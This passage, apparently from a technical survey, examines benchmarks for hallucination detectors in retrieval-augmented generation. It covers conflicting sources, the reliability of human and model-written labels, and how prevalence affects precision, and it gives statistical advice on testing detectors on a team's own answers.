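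The results suggest that a detector may do better with selected passages than with the whole text. On the books, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 77 per cent when it checked each claim against 15 retrieved passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 61 per cent and GPT-4.1 mini 58 per cent when given the whole book. The comparison can't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the models differ and Metropolitansky and Larson chose the number of passages that worked best on the same data. DeepSeek-v4-flash scored 83 per cent on whole texts in LongNovel, which suggests that newer models may have less need for passage selection.

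*Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (Sinha, Gamba et al., 2025) also combines long sources, natural errors and human labels. It collects more than 7,000 model answers to questions about research papers. However, the models saw at most the abstract of each paper, so they did not make these errors while reading a long context.

### When the documents disagree

When the context has many documents, some can support a claim that others contradict. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how many countries had recognized same-sex marriage, for which the search results gave 35, 37 and 38. If a model answers 37, a detector that looks for any supporting document will pass the answer, while one that looks for any contradiction will flag it. Defining faithfulness as agreement with the context doesn't settle which detector is right.

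Cattan and colleagues say that the right response depends on why the sources disagree. The model should use the newest source if others are out of date, and describe both positions if experts disagree. Some conflicts disappear with more text. For example, search snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955 for when Toyota "first came", but the full articles showed that the dates referred to different events in the company's history.

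Their benchmark has 458 questions with an average of 9.2 search results each, and people labelled the type of conflict. They chose questions likely to produce disagreement, so the share of conflicts doesn't reflect how often they occur naturally. Miao and colleagues found few conflicts in their logs and had to create more. Of the models they tested, DeepSeek-R1 recognized conflicts most often, in 44.3 per cent of cases, while GPT-4.1 did so in only 18.5 per cent.

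Both benchmarks test the models that write answers, not detectors. Among the detection benchmarks, TRIVIA+ annotators had to resolve conflicts between sources by considering how recent and authoritative each one was. Metropolitansky and Larson allowed a verdict of "inconclusive", but left claims out of their main results if any method gave that verdict. HalluRAG, a dataset that *CORTEX* uses, tests detectors on answers written from irrelevant passages, but GPT-4o supplied the labels, and the prompts are only about 7 per cent longer than RAGTruth's.

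Cattan and colleagues' questions would be a good starting point for a detection benchmark with conflicting documents. Current models could answer them from the search results, and annotators could label whether each answer handles the disagreement correctly and whether a source supports its claims.

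## How reliable are the labels?

A detector's score measures how often it agrees with a benchmark's labels. Those labels can come from the way an item was made, from human annotators or from a language model, and all three sources produce errors. As with ROUGE labels, a detector that makes the same errors as the labels gets an inflated score. The inflation can be very large when language models both write the labels and do the detecting.

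### Labels by construction

HaluEval's question-answering part and most of HaluBench label each answer by its origin, without anyone judging it individually. An answer counts as hallucinated if a model was told to make it wrong, and as faithful if it came from an existing dataset. But the model may not have made the answer wrong, and the dataset's answer may not be faithful to its source, as was probably the case for many of HalluMix's XSum summaries.

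Ravi and colleagues had annotators check 200 HaluBench items, 50 from each of the four datasets with edited answers. The annotators agreed with 96 per cent of the labels for COVID-QA and PubMedQA, 92 per cent for DROP and 90 per cent for FinanceBench. These figures are rough because the samples are small. The DROP result, for example, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 81 to 97 per cent. The annotators saw the original answer, the altered answer and some reasoning for each item, which may have made them more likely to agree with the labels. Ravi and colleagues also labelled the whole FinanceBench subset by hand and used those labels in their tests, so FinanceBench may now have the most reliable labels even though it had the lowest agreement.

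One example in the paper's table of hallucinations looks wrong. It is a COVID-QA item whose context says that the CDC developed an rRT-PCR test to diagnose COVID-19. The question is what kind of test can diagnose the disease, and the answer is "rRT-PCR test", which the context supports. Either the label is wrong or a faithful answer ended up in the table by mistake.

The check didn't cover HaluEval and RAGTruth, which supply 10,900 of HaluBench's 14,900 items. In *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, Cleanlab used the four edited subsets but dropped the others because of "prevalent annotation errors". The paper doesn't name the dropped subsets, but HaluEval and RAGTruth are the only two it didn't use. It gives no error counts or examples, and Cleanlab sells a competing detector. Cleanlab also counts any incorrect response as a hallucination, so some of the labels it rejected may be correct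 if judged by faithfulness.

The recheck by Yu and colleagues, described earlier, is independent evidence that RAGTruth's labels are unreliable. The evidence against HaluEval's labels is less direct, resting on Cleanlab's statement and on weaknesses in how the benchmark was built, such as telling ChatGPT to write some answers that were merely too general.

### Labels from people

RAGTruth's annotators agreed on 91.8 per cent of answers but still missed many errors. High agreement doesn't prove that labels are correct, because two annotators can overlook the same wrong number.

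Chen and colleagues measured accuracy as well as agreement for TRIVIA+. They trained 18 fluent English speakers in two rounds and audited their work. After that, one annotator working alone was right about 77 per cent of the time, and two who agreed were right 89 per cent of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, two who agreed would have been right at least 92 per cent of the time:

0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²) ≈ 0.92

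The lower figure suggests that some sentences mislead several people in the same way, which limits how much extra votes can help.

For the first third of the data, two annotators labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more voted, and if fewer than three of the four votes matched, another two voted. Chen and colleagues then used a statistical model of each annotator's error rate to identify and remove several weak annotators, and had three people label each item in the rest of the data. Agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (which allows for more than two annotators) of 0.46.

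The Gettysburg answer mentioned earlier shows how votes on sentences become a label for the answer. The votes below are invented, but the sentence labels come from the paper.

| Sentence in the answer | First two votes | Next two votes | Sentence label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the dates of the battle | Supported, supported | – | Supported |
| Gives the place and says there were over 50,000 casualties | Supported, not mentioned | Not mentioned, not mentioned | Not mentioned |
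| Calls the battle the war's turning point | Supported, supported | – | Supported |

An answer gets the strictest label given to any of its sentences. "Contradicted" is the strictest, followed by "not mentioned", and either one makes the answer count as hallucinated. A fourth label, "supplementary", is for remarks such as "The answer is based on my understanding of the article", and counts as faithful.

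Under this rule, labelling errors add up over a long answer just as a detector's false alarms do.

### Where careful readers differ

Careful readers can disagree about a label without either having misread the text. The TRIVIA+ guidelines settle several such cases:

| Context | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A company will pick, pack and ship products | The company handles fulfilment logistics | Supported |
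| Docter defended plans for a fifth *Toy Story* film | Calls Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar | Not mentioned |
| A page dated 1 August gives a share price "today" | Gives the same price for 8 August | Contradicted |

The first answer is a reasonable inference. The second adds a job title that many readers would accept, and FaithBench's annotators might have called the addition benign. The guidelines let annotators look up general terms, but not facts about particular people, dates or events. The third could arguably be labelled "not mentioned", since the page doesn't mention 8 August, but the answer would count as hallucinated either way.

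Under the guidelines, when several labels seem equally good, annotators should prefer "contradicted", then "not mentioned". This is a defensible choice for RAG, but it makes more answers count as hallucinated. A detector that resolves these ties more leniently will score lower even if it interprets every passage correctly.

The two relabelled versions of RAGTruth give opposite results on which of two language models works better in the detector RT4CHART. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7 raised the detector's F1 from 0.776 to 0.887 on RAGTruth++ but lowered it from 0.845 to 0.795 on RAGTruth-Enhance. Differences in labelling may partly explain this, but so may the mix of tasks, since only RAGTruth-Enhance includes business descriptions.

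### Are people more reliable than language models?

*Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o on answers from 45 entries in a shared test of RAG systems. For each of 6,742 pairs of a sentence and its cited passage, a person and GPT-4o each decided whether the passage gave full, partial or no support. They agreed on 56 per cent of the pairs, or about 74 per cent if partial and no support are counted as the same answer.

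An independent person then reassessed a sample of the sentences on which GPT-4o and the original human judges disagreed. On the sentences from this comparison, the new judge agreed with GPT-4o 51 per cent of the time and with the original human judge 31 per cent. Some of the original judges had missed support in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as ignoring the end of a sentence or treating police and security specialists as the same. The reassessment shows that human labels need checking too, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4o is the better judge, because only one person did it.

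Llama 3.1 405B also judged the disputed sentences, and it agreed with GPT-4o more than the independent person did (a kappa of 0.60 versus 0.29). If Llama had agreed with GPT-4o only when GPT-4o was right, the two figures should have been closer, so the models probably share some mistakes.

Showing people a model's verdict also affects their labels. On a separate set of topics, the human judges saw GPT-4o's choice before making their own, and exact agreement rose to 72 per cent. Some of the increase may come from people correcting their own oversights, and some may come from deferring to the model. "Human-verified" labels are therefore more convincing if the annotators worked without seeing a suggested answer.

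Ranking the RAG systems by GPT-4o's labels still gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the human labels. Errors on single sentences partly cancel out in a system's average, but not in the same way when the labels are used to score a detector, because each wrong label counts for or against the detector.

### When a model grades itself

To test the effect of model-written labels directly, Chen and colleagues had a language model label TRIVIA+'s answers, then scored the same detectors against both the model's labels and the human ones. 74.9 per cent of the model's labels matched the human ones.

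| Detector | F1, human labels | F1, model labels | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude judge, three examples | 0.692 | 0.929 | 0.738 | 0.930 |
| Claude judge, rewritten prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 0.718 | 0.913 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.757 | 0.747 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.727 | 0.685 |

The labelling model had the same prompt and accuracy as the plain Claude judge, so the labels appear to be that judge's verdicts. The judge with three examples is the same model with a longer prompt, so its F1 of 0.929 mostly measures how consistent Claude's verdicts are across the two prompts.

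The accuracies show how many mistakes it shares with the labels. Measured against the human labels, the labelling model was wrong on 25.1 per cent of answers and the judge with examples on 26.2 per cent. They disagreed with each other on only 7.0 per cent. Two yes-or-no verdicts differ only when exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of answers on which both were wrong is

(25.1 − 7.0 + 26.2) / 2 ≈ 22 per cent

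About 85 per cent of the judge's mistakes therefore counted as correct. If its mistakes had been unrelated to those in the labels, its measured accuracy would have been about 62 per cent instead of 93.

F1 also rose for the other two detectors, but their accuracy fell. The model labelled about 47 per cent of answers as hallucinated, compared with 35 per cent in the human labels, and a higher share of hallucinated answers raises F1 even if detection doesn't improve. The ranking also changed with the labels. SelfCheckGPT was the most accurate of the four against the human labels, but trailed both judges by more than 16 points against the model's labels.

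Random errors have the opposite effect. When Chen and colleagues flipped 15 per cent of the human labels at random, the F1 of the judge with examples fell from 0.692 to 0.613. When they instead used labels from annotators who had disagreed with the majority, F1 fell less, to between 0.636 and 0.682. The researchers suggest this is because people tend to disagree about hard cases, where detectors make mistakes anyway.

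Wrong labels in the training data did less damage. The fine-tuned Mistral's F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643. The test set had only 645 answers, so chance could explain part of that drop.

### RAGBench and other model-labelled benchmarks

*RAGBench* (Friel, Belyi and Sanyal, 2024) contains about 100,000 answers based on 12 question-answering datasets, whose sources include car manuals, financial reports and legal contracts. Language models wrote the answers without being told to make mistakes, and some contexts run to 11,000 tokens, so RAGBench avoids several of HaluEval's weaknesses. But GPT-4 wrote the labels by deciding which sentences of each answer the context supported.

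DelucionQA, a set of questions about a Jeep manual, already had human labels, and GPT-4's labels matched them for 93 per cent of answers. That is a good result, but it covers only one of the 12 datasets and doesn't show how many hallucinations GPT-4 missed. If 10 per cent of the answers were hallucinated, a labeller that missed half of them and made no other mistakes would still match the human labels for 95 per cent of answers.

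False alarms matter more where hallucinations are rare. GPT-4 labelled only about 1 per cent of the answers in the contract dataset and the two financial datasets as hallucinated. If 10 out of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, a labeller that catches all 10 but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others will flag about 20 answers, about half of them wrongly.

Friel and colleagues report that a small model trained on RAGBench outperformed LLM judges. GPT-4 wrote both the training and the test labels, so the small model may have gained some of its advantage by learning GPT-4's mistakes.

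Researchers still use these labels. In 2026, Jia and colleagues tested their detector on RAGBench's HotpotQA and DelucionQA subsets. They describe DelucionQA as human-labelled. That is true of the original dataset, but Friel and colleagues generated new answers for RAGBench and had GPT-4 label them.

GPT-4o's labels in HalluRAG cover whole sentences, so *CORTEX* counted every word of a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated when it scored detectors word by word. A detector that marked only the wrong date in such a sentence would lose points for leaving the correct words unmarked.

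### The ceiling on measured accuracy

If 8 per cent of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a detector that never makes a mistake will have a measured accuracy of 92 per cent. Its F1 can be much lower. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, and 8 per cent of the labels are wrong for both hallucinated and faithful answers:

| | Labelled hallucinated | Labelled faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, and flagged by the perfect detector | 184 | 16 |
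| Faithful, and not flagged | 64 | 736 |

The perfect detector's precision is 184/200, or 0.92. Its recall is only 184/248, or 0.74, because 64 of the 248 items labeled as hallucinations are labeled wrongly, and they count as misses when the detector correctly doesn't flag them. Its F1 is 0.82.

For an imperfect detector whose mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, let A be its true accuracy and q the share of labels that are right:

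measured accuracy = Aq + (1 − A)(1 − q)

With q at 0.92, a detector that is truly 95 per cent accurate scores 87.8 per cent, and one that is truly 90 per cent accurate scores 83.6 per cent. As with AUROC, the gap between the two detectors narrows but their order stays the same. On TRIVIA+, the plain Claude judge's accuracy was 74.9 per cent. If 90 per cent of the human labels were right, its true accuracy would be about 81 per cent.

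A detector can score well above a perfectly accurate one only if it shares the labels' mistakes. On TRIVIA+, a detector that always agreed with the human labels would have scored 74.9 per cent against the model-written labels, while the Claude judge with three examples scored 93.0 per cent.

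## What do benchmark scores tell a team running a RAG system?

Benchmark scores can help a team decide which detectors to try, but they don't show what share of a detector's alarms will be correct on the team's own system. That share depends on how often the system hallucinates, and many benchmarks contain a much larger share of hallucinated answers than a good system produces. The ranking of detectors can also change with the task and with the model that writes the answers. Testing detectors on the team's own answers is the best guide, though a reliable test needs more labelled answers than most people would expect.

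### Precision when hallucinations are rare

Quotient's detector ranked first on HalluMix, with a precision of 0.764 and a recall of 0.932. Half of HalluMix's items are hallucinated, so in 1,000 items the detector would catch 466 of the 500 hallucinations. At that precision, it would raise 610 flags in total, 144 of them false alarms. It would therefore wrongly flag 29 per cent of the 500 faithful answers.

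Now suppose that only 5 per cent of a live system's answers are hallucinated and that the detector's error rates stay the same:

| Per 1,000 answers | Half hallucinated | 5% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers | 500 | 50 |
| Hallucinated answers flagged | 466 | 47 |
| Faithful answers | 500 | 950 |
| Faithful answers flagged | 144 | 274 |
| Precision | 76% | 15% |

About six out of seven flags would be false alarms. For any prevalence p, recall R and false-alarm rate f,

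precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)f)

By the same calculation, all seven detectors that Emery and colleagues tested would have a precision between 10 and 16 per cent. If 5 per cent of answers were unfaithful, a detector with Quotient's recall would have to wrongly flag no more than about 5 per cent of faithful answers for at least half of its flags to be right.

Such a detector still cuts the hallucination rate among the answers it lets through from 5 per cent to 0.5, since only three or four of the 680 answers it doesn't flag are hallucinated. But to get this benefit, the team must either check the flagged third of its answers by hand or block them all, including 274 good ones.

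The error rates will probably differ in live use. HalluMix added irrelevant text only to faithful items, which may have increased false alarms, and its mismatched summaries are unusually easy to catch. The 15 per cent figure therefore illustrates how much prevalence matters, but it isn't a forecast.

### How often do current models hallucinate?

Researchers published several measurements in 2026 that can replace the assumed 5 per cent, but they vary widely.

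*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models on documents generated from a database. Because the database held every fact, Roig could ask about things the documents didn't contain and count any specific answer as a fabrication. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model fabricated answers to 1.19 per cent of these questions, and other top models did so for 5 to 7 per cent. With 200,000 tokens, every model tested exceeded 10 per cent.

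These figures cover only questions that the documents can't answer, so they don't measure how often a system hallucinates overall. If a fifth of a system's requests were unanswerable and its model fabricated answers to 6 per cent of those, this would add 1.2 percentage points to its overall hallucination rate. Errors on answerable questions would raise the rate further.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems, each combining one of two search methods with one of four language models. The systems answered 149 questions about the EU's data protection law and 168 about a civil code in French. An answer counted as hallucinated if at least one of its claims was unsupported or contradicted. The best system, GPT-5 with BM25 keyword search, hallucinated in 20.1 per cent of its answers on data protection and 8.3 per cent on the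 civil code. The worst rate was 48.3 per cent, for a system using the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

The high rate on data protection comes partly from long answers. GPT-5 with BM25 averaged 17.9 claims per answer, and only 1.5 per cent of those claims were hallucinated. If the errors were independent, about 24 per cent of answers would contain at least one, which is close to the measured 20.1 per cent.

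The search method mattered too. When Das and colleagues replaced BM25 with E5, which searches by meaning, GPT-5's rate rose from 20.1 to 36.2 per cent on data protection and from 8.3 to 22.0 per cent on the civil code. They also give stricter rates that count only contradicted claims, but in five of the 16 cases the stricter rate is higher than the broader one. The paper's definitions should make that impossible, so those figures are hard to use.

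People assessed 2,265 answers from a live Korean financial RAG service, and *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 21.9 per cent were hallucinated. Its definition of hallucination is broad, including irrelevant answers and refusals to answer when the passages contained the information.

Vectara publishes a leaderboard of how often language models hallucinate when summarising about 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. When it relaunched the leaderboard about a year ago, the lowest rate was 3.3 per cent, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6 per cent. Rates were higher for longer and more technical articles.

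But Vectara's own detector, HHEM, decides which summaries count as hallucinated, and the company sells that detector. Its false alarms raise the published rates. If a detector's recall and false-alarm rate are known, the true rate is

p = (share flagged − f) / (R − f)

Suppose a detector flags 10 per cent of a model's summaries and has a recall of 70 per cent. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of faithful summaries, the true hallucination rate is 7.7 per cent. If it wrongly flags 8 per cent, the true rate is 3.2 per cent. When few answers are hallucinated, small differences in the false-alarm rate therefore greatly change the estimate of the true rate.

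The next table shows what the whole-answer rates would mean for the precision of Quotient's detector, again assuming its HalluMix error rates.

| Setting | Hallucinated answers | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, lowest rate on Vectara's leaderboard | 3.3% | 10% |
| Civil code, GPT-5 with BM25 | 8.3% | 23% |
| Data protection law, GPT-5 with BM25 | 20.1% | 45% |
| Korean financial service | 21.9% | 48% |
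| Data protection law, Llama 3.1 8B with E5 | 48.3% | 75% |

The assumed 5 per cent is plausible for a strong model with a simple task, but too low for the legal and financial systems. None of these measurements covers the models that the leading labs released in autumn 2026. Even the same model and judge can give very different rates on different material, so a team has to measure its own rate. FaithJudge flagged Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1 of 139 RAGTruth questions, or 0.7 per cent, but the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports 6.65 per cent for the same model on the FaithJudge leaderboard, which includes summaries.

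### Do rankings transfer?

Prevalence wouldn't stop a team from picking the best detector if the same one won everywhere. Several comparisons have tested whether it does.

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of hallucination metric on four datasets of dialogue and question answering, using 37 language models. Where labels were available, it checked how well each metric agreed with them. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, scored between 0.74 and 0.83 on three sets of conversations from the Begin benchmark. On HaluEval, it scored 0.49 for dialogue and 0.53 for question answering, about the same as guessing. A metric that compares the wording of an answer with its source scored 0.83 on HaluEval's question answering but 0.43 on one of the Begin sets.

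GPT-4 as a judge was the most consistent, scoring between 0.66 and 0.84, although Critic beat it on two of the three Begin sets. One finding explains why the study's subtitle calls hallucination detection a "mirage". On two Begin sets where most answers were hallucinated, two metrics labelled every answer as a hallucination, so they agreed with better metrics on most items without being able to tell good answers from bad.

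OpenHalDet, the comparison by Li and colleagues, shows how much a detector's score can depend on which model wrote the answers. They had four models answer RAGTruth's prompts and ran the same detectors on each model's answers. The table gives each detector's AUROC as a percentage, with its rank among the 17 methods in brackets.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
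| PRISM | 80.2 (1st) | 62.0 (4th) | 60.3 (9th) | 69.0 (7th) |
| MIND | 65.2 (10th) | 62.9 (2nd) | 79.2 (1st) | 83.7 (1st) |
| SAPLMA | 78.0 (2nd) | 70.3 (1st) | 73.4 (2nd) | 76.4 (2nd) |
| SelfCheckGPT, inference version | 71.3 (5th) | 60.6 (5th) | 67.9 (5th) | 70.0 (6th) |

A team that chose PRISM for its results on Llama 3.1 8B and then switched to Qwen3 8B would have a mediocre detector. SAPLMA and SelfCheckGPT ranked almost the same across models, so some rankings transfer. PRISM, MIND and SAPLMA all read the internal states of the model that wrote the answer, so their performance likely depends on that model. SelfCheckGPT needs only text, but Li and colleagues found that generating extra answers takes much more computation without always improving detection.

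OpenHalDet has limits as a guide for RAG. It leaves out the detectors that RAG teams most often consider, such as HHEM, Lynx and judges that check an answer against the context. Also, none of the hundreds of scores in its main table is below 50, the level of guessing, though many are so close that some should fall below it by chance. The researchers may have reversed the output of detectors that did worse than guessing, which a team couldn't do without labelled answers of its own.

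Cleanlab's comparison, *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, tests such detectors, but one of them is the company's own product, the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM). The comparison covers TLM, a simple LLM judge, HHEM, Lynx and Prometheus, a trained judge, on six datasets. TLM and the simple judge did best on two sets of financial questions. Prometheus and TLM did best on medical abstracts and on plain-language explanations. On DROP, only TLM and the simple judge appeared useful. Some detectors did little better than guessing on some datasets.

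TLM was among the top two on all six datasets. This may reflect its quality, but Cleanlab chose the datasets and the settings. Cleanlab also labels answers by correctness rather than faithfulness, so its test also rewards detectors that recognize false answers even when the context supports them. It left out Lynx's results on four datasets, including FinanceBench, on which Lynx did fairly well and which was not in the training data that Ravi and colleagues describe.

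The most encouraging evidence, at least for summaries, comes from Tamber and colleagues, who tested the same detectors on four datasets. GPT-4o with one of the prompts had the best balanced accuracy on RAGTruth, was within about two points of the best on two other datasets, and was about six points behind on FaithBench. Llama 3.1 8B with the same prompt did badly on all four, scoring between 51 and 64 per cent. Broad differences between strong and weak detectors seem to carry over from one dataset to another, but the order of the strongest few does not, since a different combination of model and prompt came first on each dataset.

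Detectors that depend on training or tuning transfer less well. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* found that none of the methods tested did better than random on data unlike their training data. Huang and Lane found that trained detectors transfer poorly partly because they tend to mark about the same share of text as was hallucinated in their training data. Most of RAGTruth's training summaries contain little hallucinated text, and a detector trained on them marked too little on other data. In PsiloQA's training set, 96 per cent of examples contain a hallucination, and a detector trained on it marked too much.

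### What a local test should include

A team can avoid most of the faults described in earlier sections by testing detectors on a random sample of real requests to its own system, keeping the exact context retrieved and the answer generated for each. The sample will contain the errors the system actually makes, at the rate it makes them, with realistic answer lengths and the irrelevant passages it retrieves. A sample chosen from user complaints would contain more errors but leave out those that users didn't notice.

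Two people should label each answer independently, without seeing any detector's verdict, and a third should settle disagreements. The labellers need written rules for cases such as true statements that the context doesn't support. Careful labelling matters most when hallucinations are rare, because even a few faithful answers wrongly marked as hallucinations can distort the results.

The team should then report recall and false-alarm rates separately for each task, for short and long answers, and for short and long contexts. An overall score could hide that a detector works on questions but rejects nearly every summary, as happened on HalluMix.

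Detectors' scores should appear alongside those of two baselines, one that flags every answer and one that flags answers by length alone, because a detector that can't beat both isn't worth paying for.

The team also has to choose the cut-off using different answers from those in the final test, or the result will look better than it should. A recall target alone isn't enough either. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) set cut-offs for a detector based on text similarity to catch about 95 per cent of hallucinations. On one set of synthetic errors, the detector met this target without any false alarms. It also met the target on RAGTruth, but flagged 87.7 per cent of the faithful answers.

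A limit on false alarms is often easier to set reliably, because faithful answers are plentiful. With several hundred faithful answers, the team can find the score that only 5 per cent of them exceed, then check how many hallucinations the detector catches at that cut-off.

The test needs repeating whenever the language model changes, since the share of answers that contain hallucinations may change too. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports hallucination rates for Llama 2 7B and GPT-4 on RAGTruth's questions. At those rates, replacing Llama 2 7B with GPT-4 would cut the precision of a detector with Quotient's error rates on HalluMix from 77 to 13 per cent, even though the system would hallucinate far less often.

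The detector may still separate good answers from bad after the team switches to a new model. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, one detector's AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.85 across RAGTruth answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and two Llama 2 models. However, that detector was specialised for RAGTruth, so the result doesn't show how it would handle a model it had never seen. The detector also needs retesting when the search method changes, given how much the search method affected GPT-5's hallucination rate in the legal systems.

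### How many answers to label

Rare hallucinations make recall hard to measure. If a team labels 1,000 answers and 5 per cent are hallucinated, it has only 50 hallucinations to test with. For a detector that catches 40 of them, the 95 per cent margin of error on its recall is about

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.11

The true recall could therefore be anywhere from about 69 to 91 per cent. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would take about 246 hallucinations, which means labelling nearly 5,000 answers. Splitting the original 50 hallucinations evenly between three tasks would widen the margin to about 19 points for each task.

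The same 1,000 answers give much more precise estimates of other quantities. A false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, because it is based on 950 faithful answers. The prevalence of unfaithful answers would have a margin of about 1.4 points.

A sample with only 50 hallucinations can't reliably distinguish detectors that perform similarly. Suppose one detector catches 40 of the 50 and another catches 35, with eight caught only by the first and three only by the second. If the two were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 23 per cent of the time.

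Concentrating labels on flagged answers, where most of the hallucinations are, gives a good estimate of a detector's precision but a poor one of its recall. In a pool of 20,000 answers, 1,000 of them hallucinated, a detector might flag 800 of the hallucinated answers and 1,900 faithful ones. Labelling 500 flagged answers would put its precision, 30 per cent, within about 4 points. Labelling 500 unflagged answers as well would find only about six missed hallucinations, so recall could be anywhere from about 64 to 91 per cent. A simple random sample of 1,000 answers would measure recall slightly better.

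### What public benchmarks are still good for

A team can use public benchmarks to rule out hopeless detectors before testing the rest on labeled examples. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B did poorly on all four of Tamber and colleagues' datasets, which is enough reason to drop it with the prompt they used. The best benchmarks for this purpose have naturally occurring errors and a task similar to the team's own. A high score is weaker evidence than a low one, especially if the detector was trained on data similar to the benchmark's.

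Public benchmarks also make good regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. If a team rewrites its judge's prompt, or a vendor updates the model behind it, the team can run the same few thousand items before and after to see whether the verdicts have changed. A sudden jump in false alarms is a useful warning even if the items don't closely resemble the team's traffic.

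Researchers and vendors need public benchmarks so that others can check their results. Companies can rarely publish customers' questions and documents, so results from private tests are hard to verify. With a public benchmark, another group can rerun the detectors, as Liu and colleagues did with Lynx, or find errors in the labels, as Yu and colleagues did with RAGTruth.

### Choosing by the cost of mistakes

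Even if a benchmark measured recall and false alarms perfectly, a team would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to catch more errors. In a system that answers questions about drug doses, a missed error could injure someone, while a false alarm might take up two minutes of a pharmacist's time. In a system that suggests restaurants, blocking a third of good answers would probably annoy users more than an occasional wrong closing time.

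F1 doesn't account for the different consequences of missing a hallucination and flagging a faithful answer. In Cho and colleagues' tests on planted errors in Korean financial dialogues, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B had similar F1 scores, 0.674 and 0.655, but made very different errors. Llama caught 96 per cent of hallucinations but wrongly flagged 88 per cent of faithful answers, while Qwen caught 53 per cent and wrongly flagged about 9 per cent.

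The table applies those rates to 1,000 answers, 50 of which contain hallucinations. The last column shows when each option does the least total harm, based on how many false alarms are as bad as one missed hallucination. Correct flags are counted as harmless.

| Option | Missed hallucinations | False alarms | Cheapest if one miss costs as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 50 | 0 | Up to 3 false alarms |
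| Qwen3-8B | 23 | 89 | 3 to 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 840 | 35 to 52 |
| Check every answer | 0 | 950 | More than 52 |

Llama has the higher F1 but is the best option only in a narrow range, where it saves little compared with checking everything. Qwen is the better choice over a much wider range, although it misses nearly half the hallucinations.

If a detector gives a reliable probability of hallucination, the relative harm of misses and false alarms also determines the cut-off. When a miss is M times as bad as a false alarm, the team should flag any answer whose probability of being hallucinated is above 1/(1 + M). This cut-off is 5 per cent at M = 19 and 50 per cent at M = 1. One system may need several cut-offs if some of its answers matter much more than others.
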